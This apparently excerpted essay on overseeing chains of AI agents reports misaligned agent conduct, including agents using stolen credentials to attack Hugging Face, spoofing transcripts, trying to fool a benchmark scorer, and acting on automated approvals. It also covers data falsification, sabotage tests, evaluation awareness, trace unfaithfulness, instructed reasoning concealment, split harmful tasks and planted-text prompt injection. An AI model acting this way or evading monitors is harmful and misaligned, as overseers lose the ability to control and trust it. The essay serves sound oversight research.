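Defenders of opacity can say that few companies would realistically use a protocol that required disclosure. If A2A had required its backers to reveal their agents' reasoning, those with the most valuable methods and data would have had the most reason to stay away. Companies would then have gone back to writing custom connections for each partner, with no common task records. Some could not have complied anyway, because their model developers withhold the reasoning. A compulsory field for reasons is also easy to fill with text that sounds convincing. And A has always bought services without reading the supplier's working notes, judging a broker by price, results and reputation.

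The point about adoption is plausible, though A2A's growth is only weak evidence for it. The growth shows that companies accept an opaque protocol, but they might have accepted a more demanding one too.

The comparison with a human broker is less convincing, because a broker can answer questions about a decision months later, while B's agent leaves only the records that B chose to keep. Results are also a poor guide. Tomašev and colleagues observe that when an outcome is hard to verify, the client needs either a highly trusted delegate or expensive oversight. A will see whether the boxes arrive, but may never find out whether the cheaper rival would have delivered them too.

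The best reply to the defenders is that nearly all their arguments concern disclosure to the counterparty. A protocol or contract could require B to keep certain records and open them to an agreed auditor, while A receives nothing more than it does now. A would not see B's supplier list, and no rival would get data to train its models on. B might still refuse, but it could no longer cite trade secrets as the reason.

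Tomašev and colleagues point out that rigorous monitoring can cost so much that a human becomes the cheaper choice for high-stakes work, and few retailers would pay for a full audit to recover $20,000. A and B would more likely share the cost of occasional checks across many orders. Even then, the auditor could examine only the records B holds. For the reasoning itself, those may be a summary and a file of encrypted blocks.

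## What does an overseer lose without the subagent's reasoning?

An overseer who cannot read a subagent's reasoning often cannot tell a good decision from a bad one, because both can produce the same output. A calculation for the boxes purchase, using hypothetical figures, illustrates the loss.

Suppose company A's staff think there is a 10% chance that company B's agent chose the more expensive supplier for a bad reason, such as a commission. The agent explains its choice as "for reliability". If it is equally likely to write this whether its reason is good or bad, the explanation gives the staff no evidence either way, so their estimate stays at 10%.

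Suppose A's staff can also read the reasoning trace, and it includes a remark about which suppliers pay B. Such a remark might appear in 90% of the bad cases and 10% of the honest ones. Of the 1,000 recommendations, 90 bad ones and 90 honest ones would include it, so the estimated chance that this recommendation is bad rises to 50%.

The difference affects whether A should pay for a review. A bad recommendation wastes $20,000, so the expected waste is $2,000 if the chance of a bad recommendation is 10% and $10,000 if it is 50%. A $5,000 review that would prevent the whole loss is worth buying only at 50%. The trace could also help B. If it contained no such remark, the estimate would fall to about 1%, because only 10 of the 820 recommendations with clean traces would be bad.

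All of this depends on the factor of nine. If the remark were as common in honest traces as in bad ones, A would learn nothing from it. Experiments on monitoring give some idea of when reasoning is informative.

### Monitors with and without the reasoning

Researchers usually call the reasoning trace a chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, explains why it should contain useful evidence. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, information passes up through a stack of layers as the model produces each piece of text. A result from a late layer can return to an early layer only through text the model has already written. The model can therefore work through a short chain of steps without writing anything, but for a long chain it has to use its written reasoning as working memory.

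OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model released in September, compares monitors that see different parts of the model's work. In each test, Astra does a task, a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, answers a question about what Astra did, and OpenAI checks the answer against a known label. The questions include whether a hint in the input changed Astra's answer, which steps it took to solve a problem, and whether it cheated on a coding task. Most of the tests come from a suite that Guan and colleagues published in 2025.

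| Monitor | What it reads besides the task | Who could run it on B's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Action-only | Tool calls, their results and the final output | B |
| Reasoning-only | The reasoning trace | B if it runs an open model, otherwise usually the model's developer |
| Full-context | Both | The same companies as for reasoning-only |

Monitors that could read the reasoning, with or without the actions, scored substantially higher than monitors that could read only the actions. Scores also generally rose as Astra wrote longer reasoning. The score multiplies the share of real cases that the monitor catches by the share of harmless cases that it clears, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero. OpenAI reports this combined score at each length of reasoning rather than a single detection rate or false-alarm rate.

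Even the action-only monitor reads every tool call, but A sees only its own request and whatever B's agent sends back. A's disadvantage is therefore probably larger than the one OpenAI measured.

An overseer loses less without the reasoning when the misbehaviour is highly destructive, because, according to OpenAI, such actions are usually incriminating enough for an action-only monitor to flag. In one test, OpenAI told Astra to do a genuine coding task while secretly sabotaging a service, for example by disabling monitoring. Monitors with access to its actions did significantly better than the one with access only to its reasoning. Astra almost never evaded a monitor that had access to both when OpenAI set it to catch as much as possible, with little concern for false alarms. It had more success against the system OpenAI actually uses, sometimes avoiding the top-priority alert that pages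 the security team.

Deliberate underperformance is harder to detect from a model's actions, because a poor result looks much the same whether the model failed or held back. *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), from the evaluation organisation METR, describes how an AI review of the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 helped establish that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The review also caught many cases of cheating.

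Favouring a supplier is more like underperformance than sabotage. B's agent is supposed to recommend a supplier, so the recommendation itself is not suspicious, and only the reasons for it could be wrong.

An agent's reasoning can also reveal that an action was less careful than it seemed. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated security exercises where it could attack targets outside its assignment. OpenAI reports that Astra often asked for permission first, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies. In some of those cases, its raw reasoning shows that it recognised the replies were automated. An action log would contain a request, a reply and an action, so the agent would appear to have waited for approval. A2A's authorisation pauses could leave a similarly reassuring record if one agent asks for consent and another agent answers.

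Two other experiments are consistent with OpenAI's results. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) found that access to an agent's reasoning improved detection when the agent openly described a hidden side task in that reasoning but left no evidence of it in its tool calls. The researchers still relied mainly on action-only monitoring, because it works even when the reasoning is missing or unfaithful.

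*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested models that run each piece of text through the same layers several times, which lets them do more computation without writing it out. Monitors that saw only the models' actions did much worse than monitors that saw the reasoning. In several examples, the instructions asked for a brief explanation, but a small model's final answer left out its connection to a hint in the input, which the earlier reasoning had made explicit. These examples were chosen as illustrations, so they don't show how common the problem is. But A faces the same risk if B's agent sends a short answer and the important part stays in the trace.

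### When the trace misleads

A trace can be useful to an overseer without being a complete account of how the model reached its answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes faithful traces, which reflect the model's actual reasoning, from monitorable ones, which a monitor can use to tell whether the model is doing something dangerous. A monitorable trace has to contain the incriminating reasoning in readable form whenever a harmful action needs reasoning. A's overseers could manage without half of the price comparison, but they would need the trace to include the commission.

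*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviews the ways a trace can be unfaithful and the tests for each. The middle column below applies them to B's agent.

| What goes wrong | What it might look like at B | How researchers test for it |
|---|---|---|
| The model settles on an answer and then writes reasons for it | The agent prefers the supplier that pays B, then writes about delivery times | Add a hint that changes the answer and check whether the trace mentions it |
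| The model needs to write text to reach its answer, but the words do not reflect the work | The trace is a plausible comparison that has little to do with how the agent ranked the suppliers | Alter the trace and check whether performance falls as expected |
| The model hides information in its choice of words | An innocent-looking paragraph encodes the commission rate | Reword the trace without changing its apparent meaning and check whether performance falls |

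No single test detects all of these. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text. But in a test about health questions, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers, while its reasoning gave a rationale that seemed independent of that opinion. A commission mentioned in B's prompt could have the same effect.

This makes clean traces less informative. Suppose the remark about payments to B appears in only 45% of the bad cases and 5% of the honest ones. It is still nine times as likely in a bad case, so finding it raises the estimate to 50%, as before. But a trace without it now lowers the estimate only to about 6%, instead of 1%. An overseer can therefore take an incriminating trace seriously without treating a clean one as proof of honesty.

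Traces also seem to be getting less informative. OpenAI found that, for most reasoning lengths, Astra's traces revealed less to monitors than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra tended to write shorter traces that left out the evidence a monitor needs, and more of its traces were empty or nearly empty. The gap narrowed when both models wrote at length. Astra can also do many more tasks than earlier models without writing any reasoning. Davies and Bearman note that Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its past models but still found its reasoning legible. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that developers need ways to audit a model besides reading its reasoning.

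Visible output became more informative in the same tests. Astra's action-only scores were higher than Sol's, partly because its final answers more often acknowledged the hint that had influenced them. But in one test, where both models smuggled out confidential figures, Astra scored higher because it hid them less skilfully. A could still benefit from asking B's agent to list in its answer everything that influenced the recommendation. The list might be incomplete, but B would find it harder to defend a false list than a vague phrase.

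B may have only a summary of its agent's reasoning, because the model's developer withholds the full trace. A remark about who pays B might take up one line of a long trace, and a summary meant to explain the recommendation could easily leave it out.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an example of a summary that was too charitable. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts of OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private code repository, under an innocuous description, but Sol's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When METR asked another copy of Sol to review the case, that copy wrote that the first summary may have overstated the concern, because the other agents had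 approved the plan. METR found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing.

### Would traces stay honest if customers read them?

A serious objection to showing traces to customers is that if A chose vendors partly by how their agents' reasoning looked, vendors would have a motive to train agents to write attractive reasoning. The traces would then be less useful to every overseer, including those who had never asked for a change.

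Experiments support the concern. Davies and Bearman, citing Baker and colleagues, warn that penalising particular content in a model's reasoning during training can push the model to hide bad intentions without changing what it does. They also cite Skaf and colleagues, who found that models can learn to encode their reasoning when training supervises it.

Training favours concealment when it penalises an agent for mentioning a payment but still rewards the choice that earns it. Suppose B's agent gets 10 points for choosing a supplier that pays B, and loses 5 if its reasoning mentions the payment. The agent scores 0 if it chooses another supplier on merit, 5 if it chooses the paying supplier and mentions the payment, and 10 if it chooses the paying supplier without mentioning it. If B stopped rewarding the choice, the agent would gain nothing by hiding the payment. Training that only made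 reasoning easier to read, with no conflicting reward, would probably carry less risk.

B might not need to train anything. OpenAI measured how well its models follow instructions about their own reasoning, such as avoiding certain keywords or using only lowercase letters. Among reasoning traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), GPT-6 Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. In one example, Astra was told to think about anything except the question. Its reasoning described sunlight crossing a wooden desk, and it still answered correctly.

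A vendor could exploit this by adding a line to the agent's prompt telling it never to mention commissions in its reasoning. The agent would not always follow this instruction, especially in long traces. But A could not detect the instruction without seeing the prompt, which B has good reason to keep secret. So if A receives traces directly from B, it should treat them partly as material meant to promote B's product.

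Keeping traces from customers does not guarantee that they stay candid. Astra's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning, although OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning's content. OpenAI is still investigating the cause.

The Hugging Face case hints that leaving reasoning ungraded does help. The agents expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts, and METR found that they worked hard on ways to falsify the record of their actions. They showed little interest in falsifying their reasoning, though a scorer with full access would have seen their reasoning too. METR is unsure why. One possibility it suggests is that the models may have learned not to worry about scorers reading their reasoning, because OpenAI tries not to train on it.

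The best readers are therefore people whose opinion affects neither B's sales nor its agent's training. A is a poor choice because its opinion affects B's sales. Davies and Bearman recommend giving raw traces to qualified third parties, such as accredited researchers, governments and evaluators working inside the developer. They want to prevent distillation and keep dangerous information in the traces from spreading, but limiting access in this way also reduces the pressure to make reasoning look good.

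An outside auditor can still create that pressure if B uses its findings carelessly. Suppose the auditor reports that the agent's reasoning keeps mentioning commissions. B could remove the commission from the prompt, which would fix the behaviour, or it could train the agent to stop mentioning the commission, which would hide the problem from the next auditor. A's contract with B should allow the prompt change and forbid the training.

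### Harmful tasks in harmless pieces

Reading one agent's reasoning may not be enough in a delegation chain, because a harmful task can be divided so that each agent's part looks harmless. Suppose a supplier has planted text on its website that takes over B's agent. B's agent asks C's agent for the name of A's finance manager. It then asks another company's agent to draft a polite notice of changed bank details, and a third company's agent to send it. Each request is ordinary office work, but together they are an attempt to divert A's payment for the boxes. C could read all of its own agent's reasoning and find only a routine lookup.

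*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tests how well monitors detect split tasks within a single agent's work. It covers 17 monitor set-ups and about 6,200 transcripts. In 582 of them, a user divides a harmful goal into three to thirteen innocent-looking requests, with a median of seven.

Some monitors did well on the usual measure, where 1 means that a monitor ranks every harmful transcript above every harmless one and 0.5 is no better than chance. Monitors that judged the agent's actions scored 0.95 on split tasks and 0.99 on transcripts in which a tool result contained planted instructions. Monitors that judged the content of the conversation scored only 0.52 on the transcripts with planted instructions.

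The timing of the warnings was much worse. Pramod and colleagues also counted a warning as successful only if it came after the agent first committed to something harmful and before it completed the goal. They allowed false alarms on no more than 10% of harmless transcripts. In one transcript, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A warning at message 1 would stop the agent before it had done anything wrong, and a warning at message 71 would come too late. All of the monitors timed their warnings poorly on split tasks.

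This is the result that matters for A's automated monitors, because a payment sent to a fraudster's account may be impossible to recover, so a correct warning the next morning helps little.

The monitors in this benchmark also had an easier job than any overseer of a real chain, because one transcript contained all the requests. In the boxes example, the requests are split across different companies' logs. Pramod and colleagues describe a related experiment by Hills and colleagues, in which an agent spread a hidden task over several code changes. Monitors that were only given more history missed it, and only a monitor that kept a running tally of suspicious signs caught it. In the boxes example, only B could keep such a tally, and B's agent is at fault. That agent's reasoning trace may also be the only place where the whole plan is written down.

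*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, similarly concludes that once agents interact across organisations, some failures are beyond any single organisation's controls. The report distinguishes systems that one organisation governs, shared environments with agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. The boxes purchase counts as a shared environment if the three companies have agreed on common rules. If A's agent just found B's agent through its public Agent Card, the environment is open, and A has even less influence over what the others record or reveal.

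### Where A's own monitoring stops

*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) argues that closer monitoring of A's own purchasing agent would not help with what happens at B. The paper proposes that every agent in a chain should log the task it received, the constraints it checked, its reasons for choosing a tool or subagent, and what it delegated. The proposal does not require anyone to disclose raw reasoning.

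But it works only if every agent cooperates. Many subagents are commercial services that a client reaches over the internet, and the client cannot force them to produce the log. Solozobov writes that when work crosses the boundary between client and service, opacity returns "regardless of orchestrator-side instrumentation". The orchestrator is the agent that hands out the work, here A's agent. A's log could include all of its agent's reasoning up to the request to B, but nothing between that request and B's reply.

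B has the same problem with C's agent, and often with the model inside its own agent. If A, B and C each rent a model from a different developer, six companies hold parts of the reasoning behind one order for boxes, and A can oversee only one of those parts, however hard it tries.

Solozobov considers two ways around the boundary. Vendors could adopt a common standard for such logs, or a client could wrap the vendor's service in software that records its observable behaviour. The wrapper needs no permission, but it would add little to the copy A can already keep of its own messages.

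Solozobov also warns that a log of reasons is not evidence by itself, because an agent may invent a respectable reason afterwards. The log should therefore include facts that software can verify, such as an entry showing that B's agent received credit reports on both suppliers before making its recommendation, and not just a reason like "chosen for reliability".

Solozobov's argument is based on how such systems work, not on an experiment. Investigators can sometimes reconstruct a hand-off by matching separate companies' logs, though this is slow and uncertain. Solozobov therefore goes too far in claiming that nobody can establish which agent was responsible for what without a shared logging protocol.

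There is little direct evidence on monitoring across companies. In the experiments described above, the monitor had one agent's records and did not have to request them from another company. The nearest real cases involve outside evaluators, who see only what a developer agrees to share. OpenAI describes one case in which Apollo Research, a safety organisation, tested Astra over three days and could see its reasoning on two of them. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

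Apollo also measured how often the models remarked in their reasoning that someone might be testing them, because a model that suspects a test may behave better than usual. At one setting, it found such remarks in 41.1% of Astra's samples. Apollo had no access to Sol's reasoning, so it compared Astra with the older GPT-5.5 instead, whose rate was 27.7%. It could count Sol's false labels but could not measure how often Sol had suspected a test. A is in a similar position with B's agent, except that A would also have to pay to run 100 controlled trials.

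### What reasoning revealed about the Hugging Face attack

The Hugging Face investigation shows how much access to agents' reasoning can change what investigators conclude about motive. All of the agents belonged to OpenAI, which could hand over their records without asking anyone else, so the case doesn't tell us how well investigators could obtain that reasoning across a chain of vendors.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string, the flag, as proof. According to METR, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. In its summary of OpenAI's early account, the news site The Decoder said the agents broke in to steal solutions to the benchmark.

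Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They received about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked.

The agents had little need for stolen answers, because they had already worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained through the specified flaw. They hoped records on Hugging Face would show how this check worked, so that they could fool it. In fact, OpenAI had not switched on any such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they generated.

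An agent that steals credentials and downloads private data could be looking for answers or for information about the scorer. The difference matters for prevention, because better protection for the answers would not have removed the motive to learn about the scorer. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. METR found that impossible tasks of this kind led agents to look for ways to cheat, so removing those tasks addresses the cause more directly.

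The agents' reasoning also helped show whether they had made an honest mistake. METR found that they recognised the attack as outside their assignment and joined anyway, partly because they expected it to be useful to the other agents. Some of this evidence also came from the agents' messages, in which they openly discussed the scorer. An overseer at A could not count on such messages, because if B's agent has a commission to hide, it is unlikely to mention it to its client.

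In some transcripts, even the record of actions was false, because agents had developed a technique that made the transcript show one command while a different one ran. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the output is "SPOOFTEST". In its reasoning, the agent then notes with excitement that the deception worked. The cases METR found were small, obvious trials, but it could not rule out subtler ones. A log of B's tool calls would be valuable to an auditor only if B's agent could not tamper with it.

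The investigation was difficult even with access to reasoning. METR used roughly $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI, twenty times the amount at stake in the boxes order, to have AI agents read transcripts that were too long for people. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and it limited the published report to thirty passages of raw reasoning, so METR had to paraphrase others. METR also could not run its own tests on the internal model behind about 95% of the agents.

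The reasoning would have been more useful during the attack. OpenAI says in its technical report that its production safeguards would have detected the incident. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has also said that its system for monitoring reasoning would probably have caught the activity, but the system was not running on these agents.

METR's understanding also changed as OpenAI gave it more records. For its first two visits, it had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Based on these, the investigators thought "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages meant a stage of a joint project. For the third visit, OpenAI provided a broader set of 1,196 transcripts, and the investigators learned that PHASEONE was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. They could also trace almost any message to the agent that wrote it. If the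 agents had belonged to twenty companies, METR would have needed an agreement with each, and a few refusals could have left it with a partial record like the one that had misled it at first.

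## Can logs show which actions belong to which delegation?

Logs can show which actions belong to which delegation only if each company records the delegation when its agent acts. Ordinary logs omit it, and investigators cannot always infer it later from what the logs contain.

Company B's sourcing agent may serve dozens of customers at once. Before an auditor can judge how the agent sourced company A's boxes, someone has to separate that work from the agent's work for other customers.

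### Audit logs and traces

An audit log is a list of events. A typical entry gives the user or program that acted, the action, the file or record involved, the time and the outcome. An entry might show that B's agent opened a price list at 14:03, but not what led it to do so.

Distributed tracing records the connections between events. Each request gets a trace ID, and every program that helps with the request attaches this ID to its records. Each operation within the trace, called a span, has its own ID and carries the ID of its parent, the span that started it. According to Google Cloud's documentation, tracing software uses these IDs to rebuild the hierarchy of operations.

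A complete trace of the boxes purchase might contain these spans, all with the same trace ID:

| Operation | Company | Span ID | Parent span ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent handles the buyer's instruction | A | a1 | None |
| Purchasing agent sends a request to the sourcing agent | A | a2 | a1 |
| Sourcing agent looks for suppliers | B | b1 | a2 |
| Sourcing agent requests a credit check | B | b2 | b1 |
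| Credit agent runs the check | C | c1 | b2 |

The trace ID and the parent's span ID travel between companies in a header, a line of technical information at the top of a web request. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021) standardises this header. The A2A Protocol documentation page *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents* (2025) recommends, but does not require, that agents pass it on. According to the monitoring vendor Openlayer, A2A's Python and JavaScript development kits do this automatically when developers use the standard tracing tools.

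### Where the trace breaks

If B's agent does not pass the header on, C's tracing software starts a new trace. Span c1 has no parent, and nothing in C's records links it to A's order. AWS's *AGENTSEC05-BP02 Implement distributed tracing for agent interactions* lists creating a new trace ID at each agent boundary as a common mistake. It recommends a second identifier, the correlation ID, which the application creates and copies into every message. The correlation ID preserves the link when the tracing software starts a new trace, as it often does after a message has waited in a queue.

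This is good advice for a company that runs all of its own agents, but B may have a reason to break the trace. If A and C held the same trace ID and compared records, they would discover that B uses C for A's orders, and A might then hire C directly. B can prevent this by giving C a new ID and keeping a private table that matches it to A's. An auditor with access to the table could still join the three companies' records.

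Passing on the ID also doesn't show A what B's agent did. A has spans a1 and a2, but b1 and b2 stay in B's system unless B shares them. Openlayer can show a single trace across two agents only if both send it their records, and B may not want to send its records to a service where A can read them.

B may not have the spans, because companies often trace only a sample of requests. AWS recommends keeping every trace for security-critical operations but only a sample for routine ones, and a search for boxes sounds routine. If B keeps one trace in twenty at random, there is a 95% chance that it didn't keep the one for A's order. A should therefore ask about sampling before it signs a contract.

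### Six events and two customers

A trace records what caused an event, but not necessarily which delegation authorized it. If B's agent retries a failed search the next morning, the retry may start a new trace under the same delegation. The agent might also look up prices for two customers in one batch, so that one trace covers work from two delegations.

Mishra and Sharad turn this difference into a formal result, published in June 2026. They define a relation, R_auth, that contains the pair (d, e) if recorded event e took place under delegation d. Ordinary logs contain the events, their attributes, such as the time and the action, and the causal links between them, but not R_auth. They claim that R_auth cannot be identified from this information, because different versions of it can produce exactly the same logs.

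Suppose B's agent spends ten minutes working for both A and another customer. It uses Drive, a file store, and Slack, a messaging service, and leaves two traces, T1 and T2. An investigator could assign the work to A by trace or by tool:

| Event | Action | Trace | Customer, if T1 is A's order | Customer, if all Drive work is A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read a Drive file | T1 | A | A |
| 2 | Read a Slack message | T2 | Other | Other |
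| 3 | Read a Drive file | T1 | A | A |
| 4 | Read a Drive file | T2 | Other | A |
| 5 | Post a Slack message | T2 | Other | Other |
| 6 | Write a Drive file | T1 | A | A |

In the same logs, grouping by trace assigns events 1, 3 and 6 to A, while grouping by tool also assigns event 4 to A. This example corrects one in Mishra and Sharad's paper. In the paper's version, event 4 uses a third tool and every Drive event is in the same trace, so both groupings give the same result and the example shows no ambiguity.

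Event 4 could matter a great deal if the file contains discounts that the other customer negotiated. Reading it for that customer would be ordinary work, but reading it for A would mean that B's agent used one customer's confidential prices to serve another.

The proof treats logging as a function, F, that takes in the whole situation and returns only what the logs contain:

F(E, R_causal, attr, D, R_auth) = (E, R_causal, attr)

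Here R_causal stands for the causal links and attr for the attributes. F takes R_auth as an input, but the logs it returns do not include it. Any two different ways of dividing the events between A and the other customer give different values of R_auth but the same logs, so nobody can infer the correct division from the logs. If each of the six events belongs to one customer and each customer has at least one event, there are 2⁶ − 2 = 62 possible divisions, all consistent with the logs.

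This result is nearly true by definition, because its premise is that the logs omit the delegation and its conclusion is that they do not determine it. An investigator could still make a good guess. If they opened the file from event 6 and found a list of box suppliers, that would be strong evidence that the event belonged to A's order. However, many logs leave out file contents for privacy.

The result still matters in practice because its assumption holds for ordinary logs. B can't fix the problem by buying better analysis software once an auditor arrives, because no software can recover a fact that nobody recorded. A session ID, which labels one continuous run of an agent, is not enough, because one delegation can produce several sessions when agents retry or start other agents, and the ID does not show which delegation led to which.

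### What a log has to record

Mishra and Sharad derive four requirements for a log from which an auditor could reconstruct a delegation without guessing.

| Requirement | In the boxes purchase | Audit logs | Tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every event carries a lasting delegation ID | The next morning's retry has the same ID as the first search | No | Can carry an ID but does not define one |
| The log records authority separately from cause | Two customers' searches can share a trace and keep different delegation IDs | No | No |
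| The log records how one delegation led to another | C's credit check has its own ID, with A's order as its parent | No | No |
| Actions have the same names in every system | "Read" and "share" mean the same at B and C | Partly | Partly |

The paper's own system meets these requirements with a gateway, a piece of software that an agent's tool calls pass through. The gateway creates the delegation ID, ties it to an authenticated user or service, and attaches it to each event. It does not need to read prompts or the contents of files. If a tool call arrives without a delegation, the gateway records that the delegation is missing.

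Recording that a delegation is missing is more useful than leaving the field blank. OpenTelemetry (2026), an open-source project that standardises monitoring data, notes in a November post that an empty dashboard can mean that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. Similarly, an auditor who finds no calls from B to C would not know whether B made none or the logging had stopped.

The main weakness for A is that B would run its own gateway. The gateway prevents B's agent from forging a delegation ID, but B could still forge one. Mishra and Sharad assume that nobody has compromised the gateway, which makes sense for a company monitoring its own staff and agents. But A's auditor may suspect B itself, and would need records that B cannot alter without being detected.

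The format also requires every event to include the ID of the person who first granted the authority. This helps catch someone who splits a suspicious job across many delegations, for example by using ten to read one sensitive document each and an eleventh to send the documents out. Each delegation looks minor, but searching for that person's ID finds all eleven. But if C adopted the format, its logs would identify A's buyer. A could instead supply a code that only A can match to a name.

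### How badly do the alternatives do?

Mishra and Sharad tested the usual ways of grouping events on simulated work by 100,000 agents for 10,000 users. They compared grouping by trace, grouping events that happened close together, and a hybrid of the two that also used the user, agent and tool. Only 60–80% of events had trace identifiers. For each method, they counted how many different groupings fitted the logs and measured what share of a delegation's events the method found. The medians were:

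| Method | Parallel searches | Agents that start other agents | Repeated trial and error |
|---|---|---|---|
| By trace | 1 grouping, 6% found | 1 grouping, 100% found | 1 grouping, 4% found |
| By time | 169 groupings, 100% found | 10,856 groupings, 100% found | 130 groupings, 100% found |
| Hybrid | 1,543 groupings, 100% found | 107,718 groupings, 100% found | 1,107 groupings, 100% found |

Grouping by trace did badly on parallel searches and trial and error because the median delegation broke into 35 unconnected pieces in the first case and 55 in the second. It did well when agents started other agents, but only because the simulation happened to give each of those delegations a single connected trace.

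The paper's text contradicts its table on two points. The text attributes the 10,856 groupings to the trace method. It also says the hybrid method found only 79% of events for the worst-served delegations in the parallel searches, a result the table lists under the time method. The table is more plausible on the first point, since grouping by trace should work well when each delegation has one connected trace.

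The 100% figures also don't measure how many unrelated events each method includes, and the paper has no separate measure of this. A method that put every event at B into one group would find 100% of the events for A's order, along with everyone else's. Including unrelated events matters for confidentiality, because B might give A's auditor another customer's records by mistake.

With the gateway, exactly one grouping fits the logs, and a search finds every event. Mishra and Sharad acknowledge that this result follows from the design, not from an experiment. It applies only to tool calls that pass through the gateway, which were 80% of calls in the simulation. Their tests also did not include companies that kept their logs from one another.

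The evidence on overhead is more useful. In a small trial with real tool calls, the extra fields added 247 bytes to each event and less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95% of calls. A delegation with 500 events, the most in the simulation, would need about 124 kilobytes of extra storage. The overhead would probably be higher in a large system, but B would have little reason to refuse to record delegations because of it.

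### What A2A's traceability extension would reveal

The gateway produces records that B can keep to itself. A2A's optional traceability extension lets B's agent send its client a record of the work. *A2A Extensions* (Stephens, Bu and colleagues, 2025) describes the extension's main part, the response trace, as a structured log of an agent's actions. Each step is either a call to a tool (a "tool invocation") or a call to another agent (an "agent invocation"). If both agents support the extension, the calling agent can nest the other agent's trace inside its own.

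In the boxes purchase, B's agent could place C's trace inside the one it returns to A.

| Step in the trace | Type | What A could learn |
|---|---|---|
| B's agent searches a supplier database | Tool invocation | Which database B uses, and perhaps the search terms |
| B's agent asks C's agent for a credit check | Agent invocation | That C was involved, and when |
| Nested: C's agent looks up the rival's accounts | Tool invocation | Where C gets its data |
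| Nested: C's agent calculates a score | Tool invocation | Part of C's method, and how long it took |

Even without nesting, the second step would reveal that B had hired C. In MILO's *A2A Traceability Extension*, the fields of each step include its start and end times, its cost, the number of tokens it used and any error. If C charges $3 for a credit check and B bills A $15 for it, the cost field might expose B's markup.

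The trace could also show A whether B's agent checked both suppliers or only the rival, and whether C's check succeeded. But B assembles the trace and could delete a step before sending it. The fields that MILO lists would not reveal the deletion, except perhaps through an unexplained gap in the times.

The format has no dedicated field for reasons, but developers can add their own attributes to a step. One of MILO's examples uses such attributes to record a risk decision and the agent's confidence in it. B could add a "reason" attribute in the same way, but A's software would not look for it unless the companies had agreed on the name.

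Other A2A extensions allow more explanation. BeeAI's extension lets an agent describe its progress in free text, but the sample entry for planning, "Analyzing the user request to determine the best approach...", would fit almost any decision. tRPC Group's software can send tool calls and reasoning content to clients that support its format. In both cases, B would still choose what to include.

A competing traceability extension from aion is better for keeping B's secrets. It sends trace identifiers only from client to remote agent, and servers should not return trace information in their replies. The companies are supposed to match their records in a shared logging system. If access to that system were limited to an auditor, the auditor could follow the order through all three companies, but A would learn nothing about C from the exchange.

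### OpenTelemetry does not yet cover A2A

If A, B and C use different names for the same action, an auditor has to translate the names before joining the companies' logs. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are meant to provide common names. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, they use `invoke_agent` for an agent's run, `chat` for each model call and `execute_tool` for each tool call.

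OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* cover MCP but apparently not A2A. In April 2026 they had a section for MCP and none for A2A. In June the project moved them to a new repository, whose description mentions MCP but not A2A. Developers have proposed standard names for A2A's task IDs and task states. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the conventions as a whole were still in development on 21 August and had no official release.

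Companies can still trace A2A calls as ordinary web requests, but each company then chooses its own names for anything specific to A2A. B might record C's task ID under one name while C records it under another. An auditor could reconcile the names for one order, but automated monitoring of thousands of orders across many vendors would be much harder.

Shared field names would not show which delegation an action belongs to either. TinyFish's commentary on the conventions points out that the agent's ID, name and version identify the software that ran, not the person who authorised it. The conventions also had no field to show whether a policy permitted a tool call or a person approved it, so they are more useful for debugging than for auditing.

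Kubernetes, a project that makes software for running programs across many servers, has a proposal that would fill part of this gap. *Observability in Agentic Networking* would send two more identifiers alongside the trace, one for the user who delegated authority and one for the agent. It would also log which rule allowed or blocked each action, for example when B's gateway stops the agent from sending A's order to an unapproved company. The proposal lets companies disguise the user's ID, which A would probably want once the ID leaves its systems.

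### What Eon had to add

In her August 2026 account, Schifter writes that the biggest gap the data company Eon found in using A2A was that it did not record where an answer came from (its provenance).

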